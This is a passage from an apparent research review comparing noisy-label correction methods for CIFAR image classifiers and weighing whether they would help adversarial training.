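*CA2C*, by Sheng, Sun and colleagues, corrects labels without a trusted set or a known noise rate. After a warm-up, two networks train side by side and supply each other's labels. The first learns from the two candidate classes to which the second assigns the highest probability for each image. The second learns only which classes an image does not belong to, using those to which the first assigns the lowest probability. The method keeps a running count of the candidates and uses it to give more weight to images whose likely class stays the same from epoch to epoch.

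The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images. The figures for Lin and colleagues are from the last epoch, and those for Sheng and colleagues are averages over the last ten epochs.

| Dataset and method | Trusted labels | Symmetric 60% | Symmetric 80% | Asymmetric 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Nguyen and Ta | 1,000 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10, DivideMix, run by Nguyen and Ta | Not required | 82.5 | 77.7 | 78.4 |
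| CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues | 5,000 | 84.6 | not tested | 92.6 |
| CIFAR-100, Nguyen and Ta | 1,000 | 50.0 | 35.4 | 58.1 |
| CIFAR-100, Lin and colleagues | 5,000 | 50.7 | not tested | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-100, Sheng and colleagues | None | not tested | 41.0 | 65.6 |

These methods prevent much of the damage from wrong labels. Without correction, Sheng and colleagues' network reached only 4.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 80% symmetric noise and 27.3% at 40% asymmetric noise. Their safeguards also helped more at high noise rates. Having the two networks supply each other's labels raised accuracy by 2.2 points at 20% symmetric noise and 7.4 points at 80%.

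Comparisons between papers are less reliable. At 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, DivideMix scored 11.2% in Nguyen and Ta's experiments and 29.0% in Sheng and colleagues' comparison, which used a different network. Nominal noise rates can also differ from the real ones. *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* reached 86.7% on CIFAR-10 at a nominal 80%, but drew the replacement labels from all ten classes, including the correct one, so only about 72% of all labels were wrong.

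The same difference matters even more at 90%. *Friends and Foes in Learning from Noisy Labels* (2021) tests its method at this rate on both CIFAR datasets and beats earlier methods by more than ten points on CIFAR-100. It suggests that the gain comes from label correction and from self-supervised learning, which learns features from images without using their labels. Since 90% is the limit for symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the nominal rate there presumably includes replacements that match the true class. In that case, 19% of the labels are still right.

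At 80% noise, the given labels may hardly be worth keeping. Nguyen and Ta reached 76.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using standard training with 1,000 trusted labels and 49,000 noisy ones. SNORD's natural accuracy was at least as high, even though it trained adversarially with 90 correct labels and no noisy ones. The comparison is rough because SNORD used a different network and needed more correct labels for validation.

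Trusted labels are especially useful against asymmetric noise, because a few trusted images are enough to show which class the flipped labels go to. In Nguyen and Ta's CIFAR-10 experiments, GLC reached 89.8% when 40% of labels flipped to a particular wrong class, but 64.4% at 80% symmetric noise.

Detection and relabelling can help even beyond the 50% limit for pair flipping. Suppose cats and dogs exchange labels 60% of the time. An image labelled "cat" is then more likely to be a dog, and anyone who knows this can treat the label as evidence for "dog". At a nominal 60% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues reached 93.0% accuracy, slightly more than at 40% noise. The accuracy of ordinary training fell from 79.9% at 40% noise to 70.2% at 60%.

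None of these three recent papers tests 45% asymmetric noise, which is just below the 50% limit and leaves the right label only slightly more common than the wrong one. This may be a harder test than 80% symmetric noise when no trusted labels are available.

### Why this may not carry over to adversarial training

These methods depend on a network that is much more accurate than the labels it was trained on. At 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, Nguyen and Ta's network reached 89.6% accuracy, while a network that Chen and colleagues trained with PGD-AT reached 77.3% at its best checkpoint. If each network relabelled every image, the adversarially trained one would therefore assign about twice as many wrong labels.

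At very high noise rates, PGD-AT may not provide useful predictions. It failed to converge at a nominal 80% symmetric noise rate, so a longer warm-up would not help. TRADES can fit even random labels, but its predictions are then likely to repeat the label errors.

Some of the methods would also make adversarial training even slower. Sheng and colleagues' method, for example, trains two networks. Lin and colleagues' method is more promising on speed, because computing the corrections took only about 1% of its training time on CIFAR.

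It may be better to correct the labels with standard training first and then train a second network adversarially on the result, much as SNORD does with its pseudo-labels. If Nguyen and Ta's network labelled the training images as accurately as it classifies test images, correction would leave about 17% of the labels wrong at 60% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, and 24% at 80%. PGD-AT can learn from datasets with that many random errors, but the errors left after correction would fall mainly on difficult images and between similar classes. Neighbouring images would often share these errors, so κ might not reveal them in the second stage.

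The prospects are worse on CIFAR-100. With the 41% accuracy that Sheng and colleagues reached at 80% symmetric noise, about 59% of the corrected labels would be wrong. In the SNORD experiments, robustness on CIFAR-100 dropped significantly once more than about 40% of the pseudo-labels were wrong.
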